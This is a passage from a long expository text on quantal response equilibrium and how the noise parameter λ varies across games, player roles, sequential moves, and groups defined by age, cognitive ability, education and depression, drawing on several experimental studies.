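Truncated QRE is closely related to the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, in which players differ in how many steps they reason ahead. Level-0 players choose at random. Players at each higher level believe that everyone else is at a lower level, know the relative proportions of those levels, and play a best response. The levels usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose single parameter τ is the average number of steps.

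Suppose λ can take only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and each player believes that all others have a lower λ. As γ increases, players with λ = 0 still choose at random, but everyone else chooses more and more precisely, until they all play a best response to their beliefs. Rogers and colleagues prove that in almost all games, the predictions approach those of the cognitive hierarchy model.

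In the battle of the sexes with γ = 1, level-0 players give way half the time. Level-1 players have a λ of 1 and expect everyone else to give way half the time, so they give way 12% of the time. If τ is 1.5, level-2 players think that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% are at level 1. They therefore expect others to give way 27% of the time, which makes the two options nearly equal, and they give way 41% of the time. As γ grows, level-1 players stop giving way altogether. Level-2 players then expect others to give way only 20% of the time, so giving way is the better option, and in the limit they always give way.

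Without noise, a tiny change in τ can have a large effect on predicted behaviour. Level-2 players, who make up 18% of all players when τ is 1, always stand firm if τ is just below 1 and always give way if it is just above.

### Seventeen games, one value

Rogers and colleagues compared these models in four sessions with 74 undergraduates at Caltech and UCLA. The students played 17 games once each, with a new random opponent every time. Twelve of the games were adapted from Stahl and Wilson's experiments on steps of reasoning, and four contained duplicate options. Nearly all payoffs were between 10 and 99 points.

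When Rogers and colleagues fitted ordinary QRE to each of the 17 games separately, the 15 finite estimates of λ ranged from 0.03 to about 1 per point, and 13 of them were 0.18 or lower. The other two estimates were infinite, meaning that Nash equilibrium fitted best. Rogers and colleagues interpret λ as skill, but they warn that we can't easily compare the estimates across games, because the effect of a change in λ depends on how far apart a game's payoffs are.

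In the game with the estimate of about 1, for example, payoffs run from 11 to 91 points, but the expected payoffs of the three options in the fitted equilibrium are within two points of each other. With differences this small, the model can fit the 63% of students who chose the same option only if λ is high.

Fitted values may also differ because some options attract attention for reasons unrelated to their payoffs. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) adds these focal options to the model and can then explain behaviour in different games with a consistent λ. Eye-catching numbers are unlikely to be the reason here, because Rogers and colleagues rescaled Stahl and Wilson's payoffs to remove figures like 0 and 100. However, options can also stand out in other ways.

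The next table shows how well each model fits, first with separate parameters for each game and then with the same parameters for all 17. A score of 0% means that the model does no better than random guessing, and 100% means that it matches the observed frequencies exactly. (The scores are calculated from the log-likelihoods that Rogers and colleagues report.)

| Model | Separate parameters | Same parameters |
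|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QRE | 71% | 50% |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 72% | 53% |
| Truncated QRE | 86% | 60% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 82% | 33% |

The pooled λ for ordinary QRE is 0.10 per point, so people would choose the better of two options 73% of the time when it is worth ten points more. In the heterogeneous version, λ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.24, with an average of 0.12. As Golman notes, the pooled value is lower than the average here as well.

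Letting λ differ between people while keeping their beliefs correct hardly improves the fit. The improvement is not statistically significant in any single game, and it is highly significant but small when all games share the same parameters. A separate λ for each game would raise the score from 50% to 71%, while a spread of λs among people raises it only to 53%. Part of the larger gain is expected because it uses 17 parameters instead of one. Still, differences between people don't seem to be the main reason the estimates vary so much between games. This conclusion depends on the assumption that λ is spread evenly. With an upper limit of 0.24, the group contains no very precise players, and a distribution with a few of them might explain more.

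Truncated QRE fits better than ordinary QRE in 15 of the 17 games, and better than the other models when all games share the same parameters. Its pooled estimates are 1.57 for the average level and 0.11 for γ, the step in λ between levels. With these estimates, about 21% of the players choose at random, 33% have a λ of 0.11, 26% have 0.22, and the rest have higher values.

Rogers and colleagues conclude that differences between people matter more when players underestimate each other. This is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once. In the truncated version, players underestimate others, and λ follows a Poisson distribution instead of a uniform one, so some players choose at random and a few are very precise. To learn how much of the improvement comes from beliefs, we would need to fit a heterogeneous QRE with the same Poisson distribution.

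The cognitive hierarchy model does well when τ can differ between games, but it does worst of all when one value must cover every game. Its separate estimates of τ range from 0 to nearly 14, which we would not expect if people took a fixed number of reasoning steps. Because the model has no noise above level 0, small changes in τ can reverse a whole level's choice, and a value that fits one game may fail badly in another.

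The games with duplicate options show that a low λ can also come from the logit formula itself. In one matching pennies game, "down" appeared twice for Row and "right" appeared twice for Column. Row chose "up" 78% of the time, but the best-fitting QRE predicts only 51%. The model gives each copy of "down" its own share of the probability, as it did with Debreu's two recordings of the Beethoven symphony.

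### A bet that nobody should accept

The same students also played 25 rounds of a betting game. There are four equally likely states. Player 1 learns only whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D. Player 2 learns whether it is A, D or one of the two in between. If both agree to bet, they receive these payoffs:

| State | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
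| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either declines, they play another game worth 36 points on average. Player 2 should refuse to bet in state A, where betting pays only 3. Player 1 should then refuse when the state is A or B, because a bet could only go ahead in B, where Player 1 loses. Player 2 should then refuse when the state is B or C, because a bet could only go ahead in C. Finally, Player 1 should refuse when the state is C or D, so no bet ever takes place.

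In the experiment, Player 2 nearly always chose correctly when the choice didn't require thinking about Player 1, betting 5.5% of the time in state A and 97% in state D. But in states B and C, Player 2 bet about 45% of the time. Betting was still common in the later rounds.

No single λ fits all of this. The best estimate is 0.23 per point, which gives betting rates of 13% in A and 79% in D. In D, Player 2 gains 15 points by betting, but only if Player 1 bets too, which happens 37% of the time in the fitted equilibrium, so the expected gain is about 5.6 points. To match the observed rate of 97%, λ would have to be about 0.6, and the model would then no longer fit the other choices.

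Letting λ vary between people doesn't improve the model's fit if everyone is assumed to have correct beliefs. The estimated spread of λ in the heterogeneous QRE is exactly zero, because a wider spread would include some very noisy players, who would make mistakes even in states A and D, where the actual players made hardly any.

Truncated QRE fits these data best. It predicts betting rates of 4.8% in A and 95% in D, and still allows a good deal of betting in the other states. It can do both because players who choose precisely may still bet when they shouldn't if they think their opponents are more careless than they are. This experiment gives clearer support for such beliefs than the 17 matrix games, because it includes both decisions that depend on beliefs about the other player and decisions that don't.

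### Separating a player's own λ from the λ of others

In truncated QRE, players' beliefs about others depend on their own λ. Weizsäcker (2003), in *Ignoring the rationality of others*, separately estimated the λ for each player's own choices and the λ that the player attributes to the opponent. Both can vary between people. If beliefs were correct on average, the attributed values would match the opponents' actual ones. McKelvey and colleagues had instead assumed, in one of their models, that players think everyone else has the same λ as they do.

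Weizsäcker fitted the model to three sets of experimental data and found that, on average, people play as if they significantly underestimate their opponent's λ. The estimates come from people's choices, not from asking them what they expected, so people may not actually hold this belief. Someone who never thinks about the opponent's payoffs would make the same choices as someone who considers them and concludes that the opponent will choose at random.

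If an analyst assumes correct beliefs when people underestimate each other, the estimate of λ can be far too low. Suppose Player 1 in the betting game has a λ of 2 per point, knows that the state is A or B, and thinks that Player 2 decides by tossing a coin. Betting would gain 31 points in A or lose 29 in B, so Player 1 expects to gain half a point on average by betting and does so 73% of the time. But the real Player 2 hardly ever bets in A and bets about 45% of the time in B, so Player 1 loses nearly 6 points on average by betting. Because Player 1 usually chooses the much worse option, the analyst would estimate a λ of zero, even though Player 1 responds sharply to the payoffs they expect.

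## Do players in different roles have different values?

In many games, players in different roles face different decisions. A seller who posts a price has to guess what buyers will pay, while a buyer only has to compare that price with what the item is worth to them. If an analyst fits a separate λ to each role, the estimate may well be higher for buyers. The reason could be that different kinds of people become buyers and sellers, that the two roles have different payoff scales, or that the seller's decision is harder.

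When experimenters assign roles at random, any prior differences between the people in each role are due to chance. Outside the laboratory, professional sellers often deal with first-time buyers, so the effect of the role is hard to separate from the effect of the person.

Randomly assigning people to roles does not remove differences in payoff scale between the roles. Suppose a homeowner sells through an agent who earns a 1% commission, and one offer is $1,000 higher than another. The higher offer gives the owner an extra $990 and the agent an extra $10. If both have a λ of 0.002 per dollar of their own money, the owner will choose the higher offer 88% of the time and the agent 50.5% of the time. An analyst who used the sale price as the payoff for both would estimate the agent's λ to be about a hundredth of the owner's.

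### Two roles in the same games

The most detailed evidence on roles comes from Friedman and Ward, who recorded both choices and beliefs in a family of matching pennies games. Player 1 chooses up or down, and Player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 earns X points if the choices are up and left, and 20 points if they are down and right. Player 2 earns 20 points at the other two outcomes. They varied only X, which was 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1, so Player 2's payoffs were the same in every game and Player 1's two winning payoffs were always unequal.

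The subjects were 164 people, mainly undergraduates at Columbia and Barnard, who kept the same randomly assigned role throughout. In the first stage, everyone played 20 rounds, including each X game twice. In the second stage, 54 Player 1s and 56 Player 2s played 40 more rounds, including each X game five times. Before each choice, they stated how likely it was that a randomly selected first-stage player in the other role had chosen a particular option. The remaining 54 people, 27 in each role, played a second stage without stating beliefs.

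Nobody learned any results until the end, so beliefs couldn't change in response to feedback. Each point gave a 1% chance of winning $10, which should make risk aversion irrelevant. Accurate beliefs improved the chance of winning another $5.

These are the choices from the first stage. In the Nash equilibrium, Player 1 goes up 50% of the time in every game.

| X | Player 1 went up | Player 2 went left | Left in the Nash equilibrium |
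|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| 40 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 51% | 66% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 | 40% | 74% | 91% |
| 1 | 31% | 74% | 95% |

An analyst could treat these frequencies as the players' beliefs and fit one λ per role to all six games. The estimates would be about 0.065 per point for Player 1 and 0.12 for Player 2, so Player 2 would seem nearly twice as responsive.

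But the frequencies are a poor guide to what Player 2 believed. When X was 40, Player 1 went up only 42% of the time, so Player 2 would have earned 11.6 points on average by going left and 8.4 by going right. Player 2 went right 75% of the time, so from this game alone the analyst would estimate a λ of zero for Player 2. However, Player 2s overwhelmingly said they expected Player 1 to go up when X was large and down when X was small, which suggests they went right because it is the best response to a player who goes up.

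Player 1s had much more accurate beliefs than Player 2s, although all the subjects had seen the same games. Player 1s' median stated belief about Player 2 was close to the truth in most of the games.

### Is Player 1 noisier?

Given their stated beliefs, Player 1s chose the option with the higher expected payoff 64% of the time, and Player 2s did so 85% of the time. Friedman and Ward don't find this surprising, because Player 2 has an easier decision. Player 2 should go left whenever Player 1 seems more likely to go down than up, but Player 1 also has to account for prizes of different sizes. When X is 5, for example, going up is better only if Player 2 goes left more than 80% of the time.

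However, some of Player 1's apparent mistakes were systematic. When X was 80, going up had the higher expected payoff as long as Player 2 went left more than 20% of the time. Player 1s mostly went up only when they put that chance above about 35%. Someone who cares less about each additional point, or who mainly wants to win something, would behave this way. Friedman and Ward tested each Player 1 separately and, for 37 of the 54, rejected the assumption that every point counts equally. For 31 of those 37, additional points counted for less. Once the model allowed for this, nearly all the systematic mistakes disappeared.

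This kind of error can't arise for Player 2, who can win only 0 or 20 points and so has the same best response however much 20 points are worth. An analyst who counted all points equally would therefore find extra noise only in Player 1, even if both roles had the same λ.

The 2019 version of the study also compared noise in choices with noise in beliefs. Predictions that assumed subjects always chose the best response to their stated beliefs were off by an average of 30 percentage points for Player 1 and 13 for Player 2. Predictions that assumed correct beliefs but noisy choices were off by 16 points for Player 1 and 23 for Player 2. Noise in choices seemed to matter more for Player 1, and errors in beliefs for Player 2.

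The 2024 revision largely removes this contrast. It predicts each person's choices separately, lets additional payoff points count for less when calculating Player 1's best responses, and replaces each person's varying beliefs with their median belief instead of the truth. With noise only in choices, its predictions are off by 11 points for Player 1 and 13 for Player 2. With noise only in beliefs, they are off by 11 and 16. So the difference between the roles in 2019 depended heavily on how Friedman and Ward modelled payoffs and beliefs.

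### Can a role make people think further ahead?

Friedman and Ward argue that being Player 1 made people reason more deeply about their opponents. To test this, they included a few games in which one player has an option that is better whatever the other player does. These games came in two mirror-image versions, so people in both roles answered the same questions.

People in both roles gave an average probability of about 85% that an opponent with such an option would take it. A harder question was whether the opponent would expect them to take their own. Player 1s put the chance at 56% on average and Player 2s at 33%, but opponents actually expected it about 78% of the time. Friedman and Ward had assigned roles at random, so they attribute the gap between roles to experience in the X games.

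They then looked for the same difference in the X games, using a structural model of beliefs. In this model, each person thinks that some opponents respond to a coin-tosser and that the rest reason two steps further. A person's estimated sophistication is the share of deeper thinkers they expect. Another parameter measures how sharply they expect opponents to respond to payoffs. The model uses a version of Luce's ratio rule for this response. Multiplying all payoffs by a constant doesn't change the rule's predictions, so the estimates don't depend on the units of the payoffs.

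Player 1s had much higher estimated sophistication than Player 2s, and they also took longer to state their beliefs in every X game. Across all subjects, the estimates correlated with answers to the harder question above at 0.57, and the correlation was also clearly positive within each role. This is good evidence that the model captures something about how people reason.

In the 2024 revision, Friedman and Ward attribute the difference to which payoffs stand out. When X is 80, both players notice that Player 1 could win 80 points by going up. Player 2 can respond to that directly, but Player 1 has to consider how Player 2 will respond. Higher stakes are a less likely explanation, because Player 1s thought longer even when X was 1 and they had less to gain than Player 2s.

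A weakness of the experiment is that asking for beliefs changed how Player 1s played. Once they had to state a belief, they chose up 12 percentage points less often when X was 80 and 19 points more often when X was 5. Player 2s' choices changed much less, and the people who never stated beliefs played the same way in both stages. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2009) had found the same pattern in a repeated matching pennies game, where asking for beliefs affected only the player with strongly asymmetric payoffs.

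In the first stage, before anyone had stated a belief, people in the two roles also made nearly identical choices in the mirror-image games. The gap in sophistication may therefore come partly from being asked about beliefs as Player 1, not just from the role.

Giving each role its own λ would not solve all the problems logit models have with matching pennies. The logit formula uses only payoff gaps, so an experimenter can change the payoffs without changing the formula's predictions for any λ. Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, studied five asymmetric games for which logit models predict the same choices and beliefs, but players' actual choices and beliefs differed between the games.

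*Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) also rejected the logit form in matching pennies. When the shapes of utility and noise were allowed to be flexible, quantal response could no longer be rejected for 70% of participants. If the logit formula is wrong, estimates of λ may differ between two roles with different payoffs even when the same noise affects both.

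### When players move in turn

In a sequential game, the player who moves last usually has the easier decision, because they have no later moves to predict. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended QRE to such games by treating each decision as if a separate agent made it. Each agent chooses noisily and accounts for the noise in all later decisions, including those of the same player.

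In a short version of the centipede game, two players take turns to stop or pass. If Player 1 stops, Player 1 earns 4. If Player 1 passes and Player 2 stops, Player 1 earns 2 and Player 2 earns 8. If both pass, Player 1 earns 16 and Player 2 earns 4. Player 2 does better by stopping, so if both players were perfectly precise, Player 1 would stop on the first move.

Now let Player 1 have a λ of 1 and know Player 2's λ:

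| Player 2's λ | Player 2 passes | Player 1's expected payoff from passing | Player 1 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 6.3 | 91% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.3 | 15% |

Player 1 is equally responsive to payoffs in both rows, but the choices differ because a careless opponent makes passing profitable. If an analyst fitted one λ to both players' choices in the first row, the estimate would be about 0.2. The analyst would then mistake Player 1's calculated risk for carelessness, and the model would predict that Player 1 passes 61% of the time instead of 91%.

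Players usually don't know each other's λ and have to learn about it as the game goes on. Suppose half of all Player 2s have a λ of 0.2 and half have a λ of 1. If Player 2 passes, the probability that their λ is 0.2 rises from 50% to about 95%. In a longer game, Player 1 could use this information at the next move.

*Heterogeneous Agent Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Stragliotto, Rampal and Menegetti, 2023) presents models in which players differ in skill and can update their beliefs about an opponent's skill after each move. It applies them to experiments on centipede games, investment games, race games and Stackelberg competition, where one firm chooses its output before the other. In these models, λ depends on the player rather than the role, so first and second movers need not differ in λ on average.

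*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) provides direct evidence that people respond to an opponent's skill. Expert players of sequential games took advantage of inexperienced opponents' difficulty in reasoning backwards from the end of the game. They did so both when the experimenter told them the opponent was inexperienced and when they could infer it from the opponent's earlier moves. In an earlier version of the study, which used a race game, experienced players were more willing to give up a strategy that guaranteed a win when they faced novices. Preferences about the opponent's payoff did not explain the results.

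An analyst who assumed that these experts faced equally skilled opponents might count their risky moves as errors and give them a lower λ. The novices' weakness may also come from limited foresight rather than a low λ. Rampal found that a model in which players have limited foresight and are uncertain about their opponent's foresight fitted the data better than quantal response models did. Someone who can see only two moves ahead may play almost at random early in a game and perfectly at the end, so no single λ would describe them.

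People in the same role also follow different rules. Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, compared explanations for initial choices in many centipede games. Quantal response explained most of the non-equilibrium choices of some subjects, and a limited number of reasoning steps explained those of others. A λ fitted to all first movers would mix the two groups.

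Concern for other people's payoffs had a negligible effect in those centipede games, but it can have a large effect in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of, say, $10, and the responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders in many experiments have rejected offers of around $2 about half the time. If the analyst uses money as the payoff, these choices imply a λ near zero, even though comparing $2 with nothing is easy. The responders probably understand the choice but dislike the offer enough to give up $2 to refuse it. The analyst could estimate a much higher λ for proposers in the same experiment simply because money describes their aims better.

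### Attackers and defenders

Security researchers often assume that the two roles have different values of λ. In 2011, Yang, Tambe and colleagues modelled a defender who assigns guards to targets and an attacker who observes how often each target is guarded. A computer optimises the defender's plan, which amounts to an infinite λ, while the attacker chooses a target by the logit rule. The researchers estimated a λ of 0.76 from the choices of people who played attackers in an online game. This value is per point, because they did not rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1. The rewards for a successful attack ranged from 1 to 10 points, and the penalties for a failed one from −1 to −10.

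The attacker's λ affects what the defender should do. Suppose a single guard protects either target A, worth 8 points to the attacker, or target B, worth 2. The defender loses the same number of points if the attacker chooses the unguarded target, and nothing if the attacker chooses the guarded one. Against a perfectly precise attacker, the guard should protect A 80% of the time, which makes both targets equally attractive and limits the expected loss to 1.6 points. Against an attacker with a λ of 0.76, the guard should protect A about 88% of the time, because this attacker will often try A even when B is the better target. The expected loss then falls to 1.48. But if the attacker is actually precise, they will always attack B, and the expected loss rises to 1.77.

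A defender who relies on the value of 0.76 is therefore assuming that real attackers choose like online volunteers. Randomly assigning participants to roles couldn't test this assumption, because real attackers are not a random sample of any population. The fitted value also depends on what attackers care about. In 2013, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues predicted people's choices better by replacing the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. Some of the apparent noise in attackers' choices therefore came from weighing the same information differently from the expected-payoff formula.

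### Separating the role from the person

The most direct way to tell whether a difference in λ comes from the role or the person is to have everyone play both roles. Suppose sellers have a lower λ than buyers. If the gap between sellers and buyers stays the same after people swap roles, it comes from the role, but if the original sellers still have the lower λ as buyers, it comes from the people. Melo and colleagues had data on each subject in both roles, which also let them approximate beliefs by assuming that each subject expects opponents to play as the subject does in the opponent's role. Friedman and Ward's results suggest that experience in one role can affect later decisions, so half of the people should start in each role.

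In sequential games, random assignment makes players in different roles comparable only at their first decision. In the centipede example, half of the Player 2s have a λ of 0.2, but about 95% of those who pass do. If the game continued, an analyst who estimated λ from Player 2's later moves would be studying mostly careless players.

Researchers can remove differences in beliefs by replacing each player's opponent with a computer and telling the player its choice probabilities. In Friedman and Ward's game with X at 80, if the computer goes left 25% of the time, Player 1 earns an average of 20 points for going up and 15 for going down. If the computer goes up 37.5% of the time, Player 2 earns an average of 12.5 points for going left and 7.5 for going right. Both players then face the same payoff gap of 5 points.

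Their decisions still differ, because Player 1 chooses between a 25% chance of 80 points and a 75% chance of 20, while both of Player 2's options offer the same prize. If Player 1 turned out to have a lower λ, the cause could be the harder comparison or a dislike of unlikely prizes. To attribute the difference to the people, the researcher would have to give both roles the same prizes at the same odds, which would mean comparing two groups on a single task.

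## Do some groups of people have higher values than others?

Researchers have compared the noise in people's choices by age, education, test scores and psychiatric diagnosis. Studies using several kinds of task have repeatedly found that choices become less noisy between childhood and adulthood, and that people who score higher on tests of reasoning or mathematics choose more consistently. The evidence on old age, education and depression is mixed, and some of the apparent differences depend on the task or the fitted model.

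### How noise can look like caution

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a series of choices between a safe option and a risky one that gets better with every row. Andersson, Holm and colleagues used two such lists in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2016). In the first, the safe option pays 30 or 50 Danish crowns, depending on a coin toss. The risky option pays either 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rises from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the tenth. Someone who makes no mistakes typically starts with the safe option and switches once the prize is large enough. The later they switch, the more risk-averse they are.

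Suppose two people both value x crowns at x to the power 0.75. This corresponds to a risk aversion r of 0.25, the average that Andersson and colleagues estimated for their sample. One person has a λ of 2 and the other a λ of 0.2. This is how often each would choose the safe option:

| Row | Large prize of the risky option | Safe choices at λ = 2 | Safe choices at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 99.9% | 66% |
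| 2 | 70 | 98% | 60% |
| 3 | 80 | 82% | 54% |
| 4 | 90 | 28% | 48% |
| 5 | 100 | 3% | 42% |
| 6 | 110 | 0.3% | 36% |
| 7 | 120 | under 0.1% | 31% |
| 8 | 140 | under 0.1% | 22% |
| 9 | 170 | under 0.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 220 | under 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected number | | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Without mistakes, both people would choose the safe option only in the first three rows. The noisier person makes more safe choices because a mistake produces a safe choice in seven rows and a risky one in only three. An analyst who saw four safe choices and ignored noise would infer an r between 0.32 and 0.44.

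In the second list, the safe option pays 25 or 45 crowns, and the large prize of the risky option starts at 40 and rises slowly at first. Without mistakes, the same two people would choose the safe option in six rows, so most mistakes are now choices of the risky option. The person with a λ of 2 makes 6.0 safe choices on average, and the person with a λ of 0.2 makes 4.8. Five safe choices on this list imply an r between 0 and 0.16. The noisier person therefore looks bolder than they really are on this list, although they looked more cautious than they are on the first.

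Andersson and colleagues found this pattern. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online and gave them a reasoning test with 20 puzzles. Among the 1,756 people who completed the first list with at least one choice of each kind, those with higher test scores made fewer safe choices (a correlation of −0.073). Among the 1,142 people on the second list, those with higher scores made more safe choices (0.114). The reversal also appeared among the 905 people who completed both lists, so it didn't come from comparing different samples. If high scorers simply liked risk more, they would have made fewer safe choices on both lists.

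Earlier studies of German adults, Chilean school leavers and trainee truck drivers had found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more risk-averse. Andersson and colleagues argue that this pattern may reflect random mistakes rather than caution, because the studies mainly used lists on which mistakes add safe choices. The explanation matters for policy. For example, people with low scores are less likely to own shares. If they dislike risk, there is no reason to push them into the stock market, but if they stay out by mistake, clearer information could help them.

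Andersson and colleagues also estimated risk aversion and noise together. When they assumed that everyone had the same noise, each additional puzzle solved was associated with an r that was 0.008 lower. When they let noise vary with test scores and other characteristics, the difference shrank to 0.004 and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around the second estimate still includes 0.008, so reasoning ability and risk aversion could still be related. The reversal between the two lists is stronger evidence than the change in these estimates.

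### Test scores, education and age

The estimates also show how much noise differs between groups. The model divides each payoff gap by the range of utilities on offer, as in Wilcox's contextual utility, and uses normal shocks. Its noise parameter plays the same role as μ but can't be converted exactly into a logit λ. The next table starts with a person of average noise and changes one characteristic at a time. The last column, calculated from the estimates, shows how often each person would choose the better of two options when the gap is a tenth of the range.

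| Person | Noise | Takes the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Average noise | 0.228 | 67% |
| Test score one standard deviation higher | 0.200 | 69% |
| At least four years of higher education instead of basic schooling | 0.170 | 72% |
| 30 years older | 0.318 | 62% |

The difference for test scores is small, but it recurs in other studies. Andersson and colleagues cite two of them. Huck and Weizsäcker (1999) found that people with lower mathematics grades chose more randomly between lotteries, and Dave and colleagues (2010) found that people with higher mathematics scores made less noisy choices but had similar risk preferences. A similar link appears when people learn from rewards. In *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025), young people with higher cognitive ability responded more strongly to how often an option had won.

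Von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, in *Heterogeneity in risky choice behavior in a broad population*, studied lottery choices by a representative sample of 1,422 Dutch people in 2011. Their model gave each person a separate probability of choosing at random instead of following their preferences. This probability is a tremble, not a λ, but Andersson and colleagues report that it varies in the same way, with older and less educated people choosing less consistently. Age, education and similar characteristics did not fully explain the Dutch choices, so the model also had to allow for large differences between people who shared those characteristics.

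The difference by education is less consistent across studies than the difference by age. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) measured decision quality, but not λ, in a nationally representative sample of households. Relative to households aged 35–49, those under 35 scored 0.063 higher on the quality index, those aged 50–64 scored 0.036 lower, and those aged 65 and over scored 0.079 lower. Differences by education were at most 0.013 and not statistically significant. Household size may also explain some of the variation, because a couple with different tastes can look inconsistent even if each partner chooses carefully.

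Where education does matter, the cause is uncertain. Andersson and colleagues suggest that educated people have learned to process information carefully, but careful people may stay in education longer. Some people may also find these tasks more tiring, or care less about the prizes. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, found that the noise in people's choices depends on how demanding each choice is and how much they gain by making an effort. If a group makes more mistakes only because the prizes are too small to justify the effort, larger prizes should reduce the difference between groups.

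The same problem makes it hard to measure the effect of expertise by comparing professionals with students. A professional trader has more practice than a student but is usually also older and richer. According to the Danish estimates, being 30 years older would lower the trader's accuracy by about five percentage points in the example above, which could hide a benefit of experience. Experience can also help in ways other than raising λ. Rampal's expert players, for instance, did well against novices partly because they recognised that the novices couldn't think far ahead.

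### From childhood to adulthood

Most evidence on children comes from learning tasks like those of Eckstein and colleagues, where λ applies to learned values. *Expecting the unexpected*, a 2023 review, lists results from many such tasks, and λ rises with age in most of the studies that report it, although some find no difference. It rose with age in two of these studies, one by Westhoff and colleagues and one by Xia and colleagues. Westhoff and colleagues asked 74 people aged 9 to 21 to choose between options that won points 75% or 25% of the time. Xia and colleagues compared 157 children and adolescents with 118 adults on the butterfly task described earlier. *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood* also links the fall in noise to better performance.

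A child who often picks the worse option may be choosing carelessly or exploring. *Developmental Changes in Learning* describes both interpretations of a low λ. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* reduced the reasons for exploring by showing participants what the option they rejected would have paid, so they didn't need to choose an option to learn its result. Choices still became less noisy between adolescence and adulthood, so a decline in useful exploration can't fully explain the change.

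In some tasks, exploration and noise change in opposite directions as children grow up. *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* describes an online game in which children learned where to move by being rewarded for some positions more often than others. Older children explored more after a failure, which helped them find better positions, but their movements were less noisy. A single measure of how much their movements varied would have combined useful exploration with error.

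Children may also seem noisier because the model describes them less well. Suppose a girl always picks the option she thinks is best, but the analyst's model misidentifies that option on 10% of trials. If the model's payoff gap is always 1, her fitted λ will be ln 9, or about 2.2, although she never chooses at random. An adult whose thinking matches the model more closely would get a higher value.

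In *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, the model that best fitted adults assumed that people learn less from each new result as the task goes on. The model that best fitted adolescents had constant learning rates. An analyst who used the adult model for everyone might therefore mistake a different way of learning for noise. The model in the study that showed both outcomes also fitted older participants better, so some of the fall in noise in that study could have the same cause.

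### Are older adults noisier?

The Danish estimates suggest that noise increases with age in adulthood, but older people's choices can be less random than younger people's. Older adults explore less when choosing between a familiar option and an unfamiliar one. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, published in December 2025, explains this with a drift diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough.

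To see how this relates to λ, suppose the evidence for the better option grows at an average rate of k times the payoff gap g. Random fluctuations add a variance of 1 every second. The person chooses the better option if the total reaches a threshold a, and the worse option if it reaches −a. The probability of choosing the better option is then

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−2akg)]

This is the logit rule with λ = 2ak. A person can have a high λ because the evidence is clear (a large k) or because they wait for a lot of it (a large a). Response times help distinguish the two, because a decision between nearly equal options takes a² seconds on average.

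The researchers fitted a model of this kind to choices and response times. Older adults had less clear evidence than younger adults but a higher threshold, which may compensate. For example, a younger person with a = 1 and k = 1 has a λ of 2. An older person with a = 1.6 and k = 0.7 has a λ of 2.24, but takes about 2.6 times as long over close decisions. If a time limit forced both to use a threshold of 1, the older person's λ would fall to 1.4. At a payoff gap of 1, the older person would then choose the better option 80% of the time instead of 90%, while the younger person stayed at 88%. The time an experimenter allows could therefore affect which age group looks noisier.

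Older people may also use different strategies when they choose between gambles. *Older adults select different but not simpler strategies than younger adults* (2024) used a model in which people select a strategy and sometimes make mistakes carrying it out. The average error rate was 0.26 for younger adults and 0.27 for older adults. The data were about 1.8 times as likely if older adults made no more errors than younger adults than if they made more, which is too weak to settle the question. A model that assumes one strategy for everybody might count some of the older adults' strategies as noise.

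### Does depression reduce sensitivity to reward?

Many people with depression have anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. If a reward means less to them, their choices should follow rewards less closely. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, looked for this in six datasets covering 392 sessions with 313 people. On each trial, participants briefly saw a cartoon face with a mouth 13 or 11.5 millimetres long (the difference was smaller in one dataset) and reported whether the mouth was long or short. Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% for the other, so people who weren't sure did better by giving the answer with the higher reward rate.

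The model has two parameters that could explain a weak response to reward. Reward sensitivity, ρ, is how much a reward is worth to the person. The learning rate, ε, is how far each new result changes their expectations. If Q is the value they currently expect from an answer and R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, the new value is

Q + ε(ρR − Q)

A lower ε makes people learn more slowly, while a lower ρ reduces the values they eventually learn. If someone has no idea which mouth appeared, each answer is correct half the time, so the two answers have long-run values of 0.375ρ and 0.15ρ. The person then gives the answer with the higher reward rate 71% of the time if ρ is 4, but 61% of the time if ρ is 2.

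Huys and colleagues found that people with more severe anhedonia had a lower ρ but no clear difference in ε. They also compared 23 people with current depression with 25 controls. A difference in ρ between the groups explained the data much better than a difference in ε, but the evidence that the groups differed at all was weak, because neither explanation did much better than a model in which both groups had the same typical values.

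The low ρ could instead reflect a low λ. If expectations start at zero, choices depend only on the product λρ, as with the value of a dollar to a student and a millionaire. Huys and colleagues fix λ at 1 and acknowledge that their task can't separate the two parameters. According to *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, this problem could affect many other choice tasks.

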